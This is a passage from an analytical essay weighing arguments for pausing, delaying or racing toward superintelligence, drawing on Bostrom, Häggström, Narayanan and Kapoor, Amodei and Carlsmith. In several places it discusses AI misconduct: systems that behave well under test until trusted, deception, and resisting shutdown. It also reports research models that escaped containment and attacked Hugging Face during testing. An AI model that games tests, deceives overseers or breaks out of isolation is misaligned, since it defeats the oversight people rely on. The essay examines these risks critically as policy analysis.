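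This adjustment may be too small. A person with that exponent would refuse the coin toss for a doubled life but accept it if heads multiplied their remaining years by a little over two and a half. Someone with 40 years left would accept an even chance of instant death if the other outcome were 102 more years. Many people would surely refuse. The health studies also didn't ask anyone to value a life of 1,400 years.

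Bostrom also considers giving priority to people who are worse off. He thinks this would bring the best launch date forward, because the old and the sick can't wait long and the poor have less to lose. Applying the formula to individuals shows how their interests conflict. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, someone with five years to live should want an immediate launch, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait nearly 13 years.

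Some people don't think the old are worse off. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living much longer adds little. If so, the young have the stronger claim, and the launch should come much later. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks people confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value the time they have left, but it doesn't show that they would risk everyone's lives to get more.

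### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom advises developers to move quickly until they can build a superintelligent system, then pause briefly before putting it to full use. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself and use its abilities in their work. He expects progress to slow once they have made the easy discoveries.

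In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away and safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year until it arrives. Research then removes risk at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months and 25% for the following year, before slowing down again. If the starting risk is 20%, the best pause after the system arrives is only 3.6 months. But if developers could also choose when the system arrived, they would do best to have it at once, study it for 1.3 years and then launch, 3.7 years before it would otherwise have arrived. The risk at launch would be about 10%.

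Bostrom also considers tests that give researchers evidence about how dangerous the system is. With such tests, developers should launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. In the scenario just described, but with the starting risk unknown, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 years to 3 and lowers the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. Bostrom warns that tests help only if the people in charge let the results change their decisions. His calculation also leaves out the problem Häggström raised, that a clever system might recognise a test and behave well until it was over.

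A more basic difficulty is that the danger in these calculations begins at launch. A company can also lose control of a system while testing it, as OpenAI did with the agents that attacked Hugging Face. If studying a system can cause a catastrophe, the months that Bostrom considers the most productive may also be among the most dangerous, and hurrying towards them is a worse idea than it seems.

Developers also have more reason to follow the advice to hurry than the advice to pause. Competition already pushes them to move fast and makes it hard to stop once a valuable system is ready. In the example, a company that hurried and then skipped the pause would launch at a risk of 20% instead of 10%.

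### Pauses that backfire

A pause can do harm even if a delay would be good in principle. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help more. Amodei made a similar complaint about the pause proposed in 2023. If campaigners predict disaster and none occurs, the public may ignore the next warning. Research may continue in secret, in military laboratories or in countries that take less care. Bostrom also worries that if companies stop training large models while chips and algorithms keep improving, the first models after the pause could be far more capable than the last ones before it, and society would have had no practice with anything in between.

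Another danger is that a temporary pause never ends. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. If the decision-makers are always healthy and middle-aged, each new group may have good personal reasons to wait another few decades, while older people die.

He therefore prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses its head start to do safety work, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. It would also be short, since he thinks any current lead is only a few months. Government bans and treaties could last longer, but he thinks enforcing them would create new dangers.

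Bostrom gives no probabilities for these harms, so we can't conclude from them that pausing is worse than continuing. He also admits that a failed campaign for a pause could do some good, for example by increasing funding for safety research.

### Deaths that waiting would cause

If a developer waits a year to build advanced AI, at most 62 million people will die in that time whom the AI could have saved, whereas extinction would kill 8 billion. On a simple count of lives, the delay is worth it if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. If the developer puts that risk at 10%, a year of research would have to remove only about a twelfth of it.

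Delay would probably cause only some of the deaths that occur during it, since superintelligence wouldn't have prevented them all. Some people would still die in the first years after a launch, because new treatments take time to test and reach everyone. Medicine might also improve without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that an effective treatment for ageing could justify a much longer delay, because most people alive today could then wait for a safer launch. He calculates how such a treatment would change the best launch date but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

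Many people also think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save them. For example, a surgeon may not cut up one healthy patient to save five others who need organs. A developer that waits fails to save people it might have saved from cancer and old age, but a developer that launches a system that kills everyone has killed them. On this view, the 62 million deaths count for less than the same number of deaths caused by AI.

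The heart patient differs from the organ donor because the person who might die in surgery is also the one who stands to gain. This is the most attractive feature of Bostrom's analogy. But a surgeon operates on a patient who has agreed, whereas with superintelligence a healthy 20-year-old has to undergo the operation on the same day as a dying man of 85. Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent.

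### What existing people want

Häggström's other objections concern what the calculations leave out, starting with future generations. He accuses Bostrom of giving himself an excuse, since Bostrom can always reply that he was only exploring one moral view and recommending nothing. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for choosing what to publish now and what to leave for later, especially if a catastrophe might come before the later work is done. The accusation has some support, since Bostrom writes in his introduction to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he had planned to cover the impersonal view too, but put it off to future work that "might never get done".

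The second objection applies even if only existing people matter. Bostrom measures how long and how well they would live, and Häggström replies that they want other things too. He thinks that if you asked an ordinary person what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in order to live to 1,000, they would call the question crazy rather than answer 95% or 1%. He considers it paternalistic to override that reaction for people's own good.

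Häggström has no survey to support this guess, and people's first reactions to strange questions aren't always reliable. But he is right that many people care about what happens after their death. Bostrom allows for concern about others. A grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while her son might prefer an earlier one for her sake, and Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. But the grandmother may also want her family, her language or humanity to continue for centuries. Other people's wishes to save their parents don't cancel out that wish, and even a person-affecting view can count it because she is alive today.

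Bostrom has answered some of these criticisms in online discussions. He says it would be highly misleading to claim that he finds a 97% risk "acceptable", because the simple calculation shows only that launching would raise life expectancy at any risk up to that level. It also ignores factors he adds later, such as the falling value of extra years. He describes the mathematics fairly, but the paper does use the word, in tables of thresholds headed "Acceptable AI-risk".

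The distinction between longer life expectancy and an acceptable risk becomes more pressing in a footnote, where Bostrom notes that *x* could also stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. The simple calculation therefore gives the same result for the original gamble as for a launch that is certain to kill 97 people in every 100 and give the other three 1,400 years each. Almost everyone would call that launch an atrocity. Bostrom replies that actively killing part of the population may be worse than allowing technological progress to continue, even if the numbers are the same. He adds that the two cases differ once people know who lived and who died. In the atrocity, a few people gain enormously while the rest are dead, whereas the original gamble treats everyone alike. The reply works, but only by bringing in moral considerations that the calculation leaves out.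 In another respect the original gamble is worse, because the atrocity leaves survivors who can have children.

Bostrom also says he is not defending the person-affecting view as correct, or as the one he would adopt all things considered. He sees it as one component of a fuller ethics, like one party in a "moral parliament", where each moral view gets a share of the votes according to how plausible it is. Working out what one view implies can be a useful first step, but a reader who stops there has not weighed it against the others, and developers who want to move fast have an obvious reason to stop there.

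### Counting future people

The impersonal view changes the answer greatly because it counts future people. A delay that lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average if only the 8 billion people alive today count. That is about as many people as now die in 16 months. On Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10¹⁶ future people on Earth, which Häggström cited, the same delay saves 100 trillion lives on average, or as many as would die in 1.6 million years at the present rate.

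Bostrom himself made a similar point in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), a paper about the cost of delaying new technology. He showed that, on the impersonal view, even a very long delay can be the best choice if it lowers the risk of extinction, because extinction would eliminate the good future that a delay would only postpone.

This doesn't justify waiting forever, because humanity could destroy itself in other ways first. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with other risks, and to increase it if the risk from AI is low. Suppose those other risks are 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% a century, and that a successful launch would remove them. In the earlier example, where the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is then about 38 years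 instead of 9.4, by which time the risk from launching is just under 1%.

Binder reaches higher figures in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), a paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with broadly human abilities. He was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more risk. That may explain part of the disagreement between developers and their critics. A company's leaders could want to survive and still take a risk that is much too high for humanity, because they will die within a few decades if they wait.

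Someone who rejects the impersonal view can say that a person who never exists has lost nothing. That is a serious position in moral philosophy, and governments do spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now. But if only the welfare of existing people matters, it would not be terrible for everyone to become infertile tomorrow and then live a long and contented life. Most people would think it was terrible, and they don't need to value 10¹⁶ possible people equally with their neighbours to think so. Even if each of those future people counted for a ten-thousandth as much as a living person, together they would count for over 100 times as much as everyone alive.

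### Wealth instead of longer life

The economist Charles Jones approached a similar choice through economic growth in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). As Bostrom summarises it, a planner decides how long to run an AI that makes the economy grow faster but carries a constant risk of extinction each year. The longer it runs, the richer everyone becomes and the more likely extinction becomes. The best time to stop depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

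Suppose AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year with a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and a year of life at today's income is worth six units of welfare. If a 10% rise always adds 0.1 units, however rich people are, then each further year of AI adds 0.1 units to every later year of life but carries a 1% chance of losing all those years. The gain outweighs the risk until a year of life is worth ten units, which takes 40 years. By then the total risk of extinction has reached about 33%. If instead the same percentage rise is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, it would be best to stop after four or five years, at a total risk of about 4%.

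People disagree about which assumption is closer to the truth. The second is intuitive, since another home adds less to someone's life than the first, and a rich person has more to lose by dying. Extra years of healthy life lose value more slowly because a person can use them to do new things. So Jones found that the planner should accept a much higher total risk if AI also reduces mortality.

The case for haste therefore depends on what a company expects the technology to do. A company can appeal to Bostrom's calculations if it expects to cure ageing and accepts their narrow assumption about who counts. It has a much weaker excuse for risking people's lives if it mainly expects to make them richer.

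## The case that catastrophe is too speculative to forbid building

Häggström and Bostrom disagree about waiting, but both reason from an estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think no such estimate is good enough to base laws on. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, presents their wider view. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge. They expect AI to become far more capable, and they think people can keep control of it without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs.

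### Where the percentages come from

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, describe three ways to support a probability estimate. An insurer counts past accidents among similar drivers. An astronomer uses physics and the record of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often large ones occur. A forecaster makes a judgement and asks people to trust it. Only judgement is available for AI extinction, because there are no past cases to count and no theory predicts what a superintelligence would do. Narayanan and Kapoor call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among forecasting experts, and months of argument changed few minds.

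A forecaster's success on other questions is only weak evidence that their estimate of a catastrophe is accurate. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never reports less than 1%. Although she exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that she is the worse forecaster under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. This is because overestimating rare events hardly affects the total score. But underestimating them can ruin it, and under the first rule a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. A forecaster who is unsure therefore has a reason to report the high end of their range.

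All this shows that an estimate of 10% could be far too high. It doesn't show that the real risk is small, since a forecaster who says one in a million has no better method. Counting the deaths that AI has caused so far and projecting them forward wouldn't help either. As the blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, this would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but only for today's AI, not the future systems people fear.

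### Thorstad's doubts

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad questions one of the main reasons for high estimates of catastrophic risk, the prediction that recursive self-improvement will accelerate until it produces superintelligence. Good ideas usually get harder to find as a field advances, and one slow step, such as making chips, can hold up all the others. Amodei says that the process has already begun, but even if it has, each round may not be quicker than the last.

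In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), Thorstad challenges the enormous value that some philosophers place on preventing extinction. Suppose every century of human life is worth *v* and carries the same risk *r* of extinction, and that a century counts only if humanity survives it. The future is then worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* on average. If we remove a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leave later centuries as they were, the gain is

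*f* × *v*

The value of removing this century's risk does not depend on the risk *r*. At a risk of 20% a century, for example, the future is worth four centuries on average. Removing all of this century's risk raises that to five, a gain of one century. A higher risk makes protection more urgent but also leaves less future to protect, and the two effects cancel.

People who think the danger is great therefore can't count Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future people among the lives at stake unless they also believe that the danger will soon fall and stay low, perhaps because of an aligned superintelligence. This weakens the impersonal case for a very long delay. But it doesn't excuse a developer for taking a 10% risk of killing the people of this century, who include everyone alive today.

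### Time to correct mistakes

*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between inventing AI methods, which researchers do, building products with them, which companies do, and adopting those products, which the public does. Adoption can take decades. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until their owners rebuilt them around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

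Safety concerns slow adoption further. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases. One of the signs it used was a prescription for antibiotics, which doctors write when they already suspect sepsis. Buyers who have seen such failures want an AI to work well on small jobs before they trust it with large ones, so a robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch them quickly would never get to run a factory.

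A clever system might behave well in small jobs and wait to misbehave until it is trusted with larger ones. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", because developers can look inside a model and use other AI systems to detect deception. They also doubt that AI will outclass people who have AI tools of their own. They predicted that it would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, claims that both predictions are already failing. It also objects that a technology can arrive gradually and still be unlike anything before it, but accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy advice may be right for other reasons.

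Slow adoption protects people only from harms that depend on adoption. Kapoor and Narayanan concede part of this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), noting that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. A model that escapes from its developer can also cause harm before anyone adopts it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began in internal tests and came mainly from a research model that no customer had access to. Defenders of the "normal" view can reply that the damage was small and that engineers can learn from it, as they did from the sepsis tool. But the attack is hard to reconcile with the claim that the risks come mainly from deployment rather than development.

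Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, writing in Noema in 2023, expect more warning than that. They argue that an AI would need people to run its power stations, mine its metals and make its chips, so killing them would be suicidal until machines could do all of this work. They compare people's importance to AI with the importance of oxygen-producing plants to people. Governments would see full automation coming long before it arrived and could intervene. The argument is somewhat reassuring about extinction in the near future but much less so about a permanent loss of control, because an AI could depend on people and still control them, as people do with plants.

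### Resilience instead of prohibition

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient, meaning able to withstand harm and recover from it, than keep powerful AI in a few hands. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish a user selling shoes from one stealing passwords. Mail filters, secure browsers and staff training stop the theft even so, and they would also work against a misaligned AI that tried the same trick. A ban protects people only until someone leaks a model or finds a cheaper way to train one, and by then people will have had no practice defending themselves.

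Governments have been wrong about such dangers before. The United States once restricted the export of encryption software because criminals might use it, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later undid the restrictions, and encryption made online banking possible.

Kapoor and Narayanan list three features of an "extraordinary" intervention: it acts on harm that has been predicted but not shown, burdens people who are not directly responsible for that harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification must be. An emergency order that stops companies from releasing models because terrorists might use them has all three. A law against training superintelligence that a legislature has debated and passed has only the first, since the developer would be directly responsible for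 a model that escaped and acted on its own. Kapoor and Narayanan's case against restriction is therefore much stronger for misuse than for loss of control.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some of their own proposals carry risk. Releasing models openly, for example, would spread the means of defence widely but might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend doing it cautiously and being ready to change course, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. Open release of the most powerful models therefore seems to fail their general test that a policy should do no harm if the assumptions behind it turn out to be wrong.

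### Attention to present harms

Other sceptics object to what fear of extinction does to public debate. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, retell a Buddhist story about a hare who feels a fruit fall on its head, decides that the world is ending and starts a stampede. They worry that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now and from who will share in its benefits, especially among people whom societies have long treated badly. They also think the people raising the alarm, many of them wealthy, Western and male, are poorly placed to speak for all humanity.

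Richards and colleagues explain how this displacement could happen. A parliament passes a limited number of laws each year, and researchers can study only so many problems. Making extinction risk a global priority would therefore take time and money from work on surveillance, disinformation and lost jobs. Rules meant to prevent extinction can also conflict with rules meant to prevent other harms. A limit on open release might keep a dangerous model from spreading, but it could also make AI systems less transparent and help a few companies dominate the market.

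It is hard to know how much attention moves in this way. Alarm about extinction might instead bring new people and money into AI regulation, and Richards and colleagues accept that research on manipulative AI would help with both kinds of danger. The argument also does little to show that building is permissible. If AI systems already help governments track their citizens, the developers of those systems have more to answer for, and someone who cares mainly about such harms might welcome a slowdown.

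### Jensen Huang and conflicts of interest

Jecker and colleagues warn that AI companies have a conflict of interest when they lead debates about ethics, because they profit from the technology. Those who play down the danger have the same conflict. Jensen Huang of Nvidia was the prominent dissenter from Amodei's call to slow down. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter article that sides with Huang, reports that he made his disagreement public two days before Amodei's essay appeared. If Huang is right to dismiss predictions such as Coxon's, a slowdown would give up the benefits of faster progress without preventing any extinction.

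Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to train and run AI, so a slowdown would probably reduce its sales. Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the Noema essay, is a vice president at Google. Their interests don't make them wrong, and matter less when they give an argument that others can check than when they ask for trust. The calculation about the two forecasters, for example, would be equally sound if Huang had done it.

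### The quality of the evidence

These sceptics share the moral principle that before you take away people's liberty, or make them give up benefits they can count on, you need good evidence that harm will otherwise follow. The size of the possible harm can't make up for poor evidence, or anyone could stop anything by imagining a big enough disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor derive the part about liberty from liberal democracy, in which a government should not restrict freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject".

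One reply is that a government that must wait for good statistics on extinction will never act, because extinction can happen only once. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that concrete evidence may come too late. But evidence doesn't have to be statistical, as their own example of asteroids shows. Nobody has watched an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, yet astronomers can say how one would do it and roughly how often to expect one.

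The equivalent for AI would be evidence about each step toward catastrophe. Researchers can test whether models pursue goals nobody gave them, hide those goals, break out of isolation and resist attempts to shut them down. The July attack was evidence about breaking out. Researchers can still only guess whether a model could then keep control against determined opposition. So the principle doesn't guarantee inaction, as long as its defenders say in advance which findings would be enough and don't demand evidence of the last step before acting on evidence of the earlier ones.

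*AI as Normal Technology* calls a risk "speculative" if the true risk might be zero and further research could settle the matter. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more observations then resolved the question. Unlike observing an asteroid, building a stronger model to find out whether it is dangerous may increase the danger. If research can settle whether the risk is zero, that is a reason to do more of it before building the next model.

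Uncertainty affects the sceptics' predictions too. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. One reader commented on their essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. The commenter wanted policies that would help on balance whether the risk turned out to be high or negligible.

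The principle also limits what governments may forbid, which is a separate question from what developers may do. Suppose your neighbour wants to light a bonfire and you have a hunch that it will burn down the street. Your hunch may not entitle you to stop him, but if he believes there is a one in ten chance of that happening, he should not light it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that forecasts may be useful to companies and that they object only to their use in public policy. Huang thinks the danger is imaginary, so he can consistently say both that a ban would be unjust and that building is fine. A developer who puts the risk of catastrophe above 10% can consistently make only the first claim.

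### What developers still owe

Even if extinction is a fantasy, developers have ordinary duties. Narayanan and Kapoor hold developers, and the businesses that use their systems, primarily responsible for preventing accidents. They expect the market to reward safety in many cases. The cautious self-driving car company Waymo did well, while its rival Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and fell behind. Social media companies prospered without taking such care, partly because the effects of their feeds on people are hard to prove. Where the market doesn't reward safety, Narayanan and Kapoor want regulators to step in with standards, inspections and audits.

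Kapoor and Narayanan also recommend giving an AI system only the access its task requires, monitoring it while it runs, and installing automatic cut-offs. They want developers of high-stakes systems to be open about their work and report failures, and they want the law to protect whistleblowers. They are less enthusiastic about liability, because victims may struggle to prove what caused their losses and fear of lawsuits could keep useful products off the market. In 2026 they added that voluntary tests before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare. A review in the online legal journal Jotwell notes that their argument does not extend to laws about present harms, such as deepfakes and job losses.

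OpenAI fell well short of these standards in July. By its own account, it tested the models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards, and they got onto the internet through weaknesses in infrastructure that OpenAI was responsible for. You don't have to believe in superintelligence to think that a company should test such models on a network they can't escape, and that OpenAI should compensate Hugging Face for any damage.

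## The case for building carefully while others build

In 2023 Dario Amodei put the risk of catastrophe from AI at 10 to 25%, and he still runs Anthropic, which builds frontier models. He therefore can't defend building AI by denying the danger, as Jensen Huang can. He argues instead that the size of the risk depends on who builds AI and how. If several companies will build it whatever Anthropic does, the world may be safer with a careful company among them.

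Amodei applies this to misuse and to loss of control. Whether a terrorist can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer adds and how thoroughly the developer tests them. The risk of people losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He also expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. He thinks developers can make the risks very small if they make the right choices.

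Few people would deny that a company can make its own models safer. It is harder to show that Anthropic's existence lowers the risk from everyone's models, including those of rivals it doesn't control.

### The Race to the Top

Amodei calls his answer the "Race to the Top", by which he means showing that a responsible practice is possible and then using competition to make rivals copy it. The name is a little misleading, since he doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of a particular practice. When a candidate accepts a job, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in it. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

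This is plausible, because AI companies compete hard for researchers. But Amodei is describing his own experience, and he doesn't name the practices or the companies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes the idea but thinks rivals may overestimate how much recruits care about a practice, because candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise it only because that is the expected answer. Mowshowitz still thinks the results are usually good.

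Embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside a company with access like an employee's, are an example that outsiders can check. Anthropic promised to admit them in September 2026, and OpenAI then made the same promise. But according to Zvi, neither company has given evaluators everything an employee would see, partly because both want to protect their intellectual property. Safety promises may therefore spread between rivals before any company fully keeps them.

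Amodei admits to "a real tension" in the strategy. A leading company can do more to get the others to raise their standards, but being ahead also accelerates the field. He believes Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall, because the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Such sacrifices show that Anthropic is sometimes willing to accept losses for the sake of caution, but not that its caution has done more good than its speed has done harm.

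### An invented example

Some made-up numbers show what Amodei's argument needs. Suppose that without the careful company, the risk of catastrophe is 20%. If the company joins the race, there is a 30% chance that it will be in the lead when AI becomes dangerous, and in that case the risk is only 10%. Otherwise the risk is still 20%. The total risk is then

0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20% = 17%

The company's entry lowers the risk by three percentage points, from 20% to 17%. But one more competitor may also make everyone hurry, which would add risk. If hurrying adds two points, the total is 19% and the world is still slightly safer with the company in it, but if it adds four, the total is 21% and the company should have stayed out.

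More generally, let *R* be the risk without the company, *c* the risk if the company leads, *q* the chance that it leads and *a* the risk added by acceleration. Entry lowers the total risk if

*q* × (*R* − *c*) > *a*

The Race to the Top makes this condition easier to meet. If rivals copy enough good practice to cut their own risk from 20% to 18%, the company reduces risk even when it loses. Total risk before acceleration falls to 15.6%, so acceleration could add as much as 4.4 percentage points before entry did harm.

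The example also shows the tension Amodei describes. Suppose the company works harder and raises its chance of leading from 30% to 50%, while the risk if a rival leads stays at 20%. The total risk, before counting the effect of a faster race, falls from 17% to 15%. The extra effort is therefore worthwhile only if speeding up the race adds less than two points of risk.

Nobody has measured any of these quantities. Estimates of the overall risk are personal judgements, and people who give them rarely say how the figure would change if a different company were ahead. Sales and test scores show who leads today, but not who will lead when AI becomes dangerous. To measure the effect of acceleration, someone would have to compare the real world with one in which Anthropic never existed. Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, points out that this imaginary world would still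 contain Anthropic's staff. Some might be doing safety research for a charity or a government, and others making a rival's models more powerful.

Two people can agree that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals and still disagree about whether it should exist, because one thinks acceleration adds two points and the other thinks four.

### Whether the top is high enough

Zvi accepts that care matters and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's models, but he thinks Anthropic's "top" is "still woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. He sees Anthropic as racing towards both better safety practices and superintelligence, and drawing its rivals into both races. If the careful company's risk in the example were 18% instead of 10%, its entry would lower the total risk by only 0.6 percentage points, and even slight acceleration would cancel the benefit.

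Zvi also notes that Amodei admits a company can race to the top from second place, though less effectively. A company that stayed just behind the leader might keep much of its good influence while doing less to speed up the field. Amodei could reply that only the leader can slow down without falling behind.

Some people inside the companies share Zvi's doubts about current methods. Evan Hubinger has said that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at full speed for much longer. If nobody knows how to align superintelligence, a careful developer may do little better than a careless one, except that it might refuse to build it.

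Jacob Coxon, who trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, supports Amodei's claim that the companies differ. Fortune (2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff, unlike Anthropic's, had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". But he concluded that neither company was acting responsibly, and so thought the difference was too small to justify taking part.

### Each founder distrusted the last

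Anyone who believes they are more careful than their rivals can use the same argument to start another company. Häggström's account of AI companies founded out of distrust of earlier ones suggests that several people have done so.

Windows Central relays former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo's account of how the company was founded. In his telling, Demis Hassabis planned to build human-level AI first and then use Google's lead to work on making it safe. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever feared that Hassabis would become a "dictator using AGI", so they launched OpenAI. If this second-hand account is right, OpenAI's founders helped to remove the lead that Hassabis was counting on to make AI safe.

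Suppose three founders in turn accept the reasoning in the invented example. Each believes that acceleration will add two points to the risk, but still expects to lower the total by one point. If none of them is really more careful than the companies already in the race, the risk rises by two points each time, from 20% to 26%. Each founder might be more careful than the last. But a founder who finds the argument convincing should remember that earlier founders may have found it convincing too, and that he thinks they were wrong about how careful they would be.

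Häggström also suspects that people in the companies have a "macho" confidence that they can solve alignment in time. He compares the belief that somebody else will build AI anyway, combined with commercial incentives, to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both would be better off if neither did. The comparison is less fair to a company that also asks for rules to bind itself and its rivals, as Amodei did when he outlined legislation in November 2026.

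### A wiser civilisation

Anthropic trains its AI model, Claude, partly on *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a document that describes the character and values it wants the model to have. In it, Anthropic calls its strategy "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, the company would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave it to others.

In a later passage on Claude's wellbeing, Anthropic admits that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop advanced AI quite differently, with more caution, less commercial pressure, and more attention to whether AI systems matter morally. The company says that competition, limited time and immature science affect its efforts to do right by Claude and by the rest of the world, but it still takes full responsibility for its actions.

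Anthropic can therefore claim only that taking part is better than staying out while others continue, not that AI development is going as it should. If everyone else were willing to stop, Anthropic would need a different defence for building AI, such as its benefits.

But Anthropic hasn't admitted that it is acting wrongly. A country can believe that a wiser world would have no armies and still be right to keep one while its neighbours are armed, though it should make an honest effort to negotiate disarmament. Anthropic likewise has a duty to help create the coordination whose absence it gives as its excuse, and a company that worked against such coordination would lose that excuse. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accuses OpenAI of this sort of conduct. He told his followers that technology companies often say one thing and pay lobbyists to do the opposite, and Axios reports that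 he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits.

Anthropic ends the passage by apologizing to Claude, in case the model can suffer and the company has unnecessarily added to its suffering. The apology does not extend to the people Anthropic may be endangering. Taking "full responsibility" also means less than usual when the possible harm is extinction, because nobody would be left to receive compensation or hold the company to account.

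### Endangering people oneself

Even if a careful company lowers the total risk, some people will think it wrong to build. In the invented example, ignoring acceleration, the company cuts the risk from its rivals from 20% to 14% but adds a 3% risk that it will cause the catastrophe itself, so the total falls to 17%. A person who believes that we must never expose others to a serious risk of death might say that reducing the danger from rivals doesn't excuse the company for creating a new one.

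The careful company lowers the risk for the same people it endangers. Its position therefore differs from that of the surgeon who may not kill one healthy patient to save five, though the two seem similar. The healthy patient was in no danger until the surgeon chose him.

Suppose a drunk man is about to drive your neighbours home, and you can't take his keys or persuade them to get out. You have had two glasses of wine yourself. Your neighbours will be in the car either way, and they would be safer with you driving, so most people would let you drive if he agreed to it, even though you would then be responsible for any crash.

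Starting a careful AI company adds another developer without stopping the reckless ones. The new company might still make everyone safer, for example by reaching the most dangerous stage of development first and moving through it slowly. But it might also push reckless developers to move faster.

Whether lowering the total risk is enough to justify building depends on the purpose of the rule against endangering people. If the rule exists to protect people, they have little reason to object to something that makes every one of them safer. If it limits what each of us may personally do, a developer may have to refuse to build even though this leaves everyone in greater danger. Critics of the second view would call that refusal self-indulgent, because eight billion people would face a higher risk so that one company could have a clear conscience.

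Another argument for refusal is that developers should follow the policy they want all developers to follow. If everyone did, nobody would build superintelligence before it was safe. Carlsmith takes this seriously but doesn't think it obliges Anthropic to shut down. Some of its competitors say they will go ahead whatever anyone else does, so they wouldn't follow the policy even if Anthropic did.

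### Carlsmith's decision to join

Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, where he eventually led a team studying the risks of AI. He left in late 2025 to help Anthropic design Claude's character, and later wrote significant parts of Claude's constitution. His essay explaining the move is unusual because he agrees with so much of what Anthropic's critics say.

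Carlsmith thinks there is a double-digit probability that advanced AI will destroy humanity's future, and a serious chance that Anthropic itself will cause this or play an important part in it. He believes no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive. He also thinks nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. The best plan he knows is to get lucky or to have weaker AI systems solve the problem. Those systems might make mistakes that people can't detect or deliberately undermine the work.

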